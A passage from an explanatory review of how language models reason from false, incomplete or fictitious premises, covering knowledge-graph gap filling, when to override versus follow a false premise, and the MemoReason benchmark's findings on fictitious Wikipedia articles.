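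El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, use the rest of the graph to fill the gaps. Their program suggests what is missing, using numerical representations of the graph and statistics about which kinds of thing usually have which kinds of link. The language model then chooses among the suggestions. This did better than comparable methods on incomplete graphs with several language models, so they conclude that a stronger model alone doesn't solve the problem.

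Such methods work because public facts form patterns, so they offer little help with a private fact such as Ana's allergy.

### Correcting a premise or following it

A good reasoner should override the premise that amoxicillin is a macrolide if a nurse wrote it by mistake, but follow it if an exam question tells students to assume it. The habit of overriding false premises therefore helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

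Let m be the share of false premises that are mistakes, with the rest being stipulations, and let r be the rate at which a model overrides false premises of either kind. The share it handles correctly is

m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r).

Suppose 80% of false premises are mistakes and the other 20% are stipulations. A model that can't tell them apart is right 20% of the time if it never overrides a false premise, 50% if it overrides half of them, and 80% if it overrides them all. Its best policy is either to always override or to never override, depending on which kind is more common. A model that overrides 90% of mistakes but only 10% of stipulations is right 90% of the time, whatever the proportion of each.

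A solver given a faithful translation reasons from the premises as written, which is right when a false premise is a deliberate stipulation but wrong when it is a mistake. A language model that translates the problem for the solver may still change a premise to fit its training, which is one possible reason for the lost negations in the study by Hoppe and colleagues. The user then gets a valid proof based on a premise that was not in the original problem.

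Clear instructions can change how a model handles false sentences. When Jeripity Venkata told GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge, it largely stopped following them. But telling a model to keep to the text doesn't always work. Wang and colleagues told their models to use only explicit premises. In one problem, the premises implied that Bob was green, and the question was whether he was white. The right answer was "unknown", since the premises didn't rule out his being both. Claude Sonnet 4 answered "false", reasoning that people in logic problems typically have one main colour.

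In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured how much models depend on familiar facts even when the answer has to come from the text. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article, replacing names, dates and numbers with invented ones while keeping the required reasoning the same. A reasoner that relied only on the text would do equally well on the original and fictitious versions.

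All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% across all questions, a 78% rise in errors. Training to reason didn't close the gap. The reasoning version of the small model OLMo 3 was more accurate than the ordinary version by 15.0 points on the real articles and 12.6 points on the fictitious ones.

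Only 1% to 3% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real fact, which suggests that models aren't simply recalling the real answer instead of reasoning. Familiar content seems to make the reasoning itself easier, but Tighidet and colleagues don't know how.

A fully fictitious article has no true version for a model to remember, so the invented details in these articles are not mistakes. The test with partial replacement, which mixes real and invented details, is closer to an article with factual errors. In all seven models tested this way, accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the article became entirely fictitious. A document that is partly wrong about a familiar subject can therefore be harder for a model to follow than one that is entirely invented.
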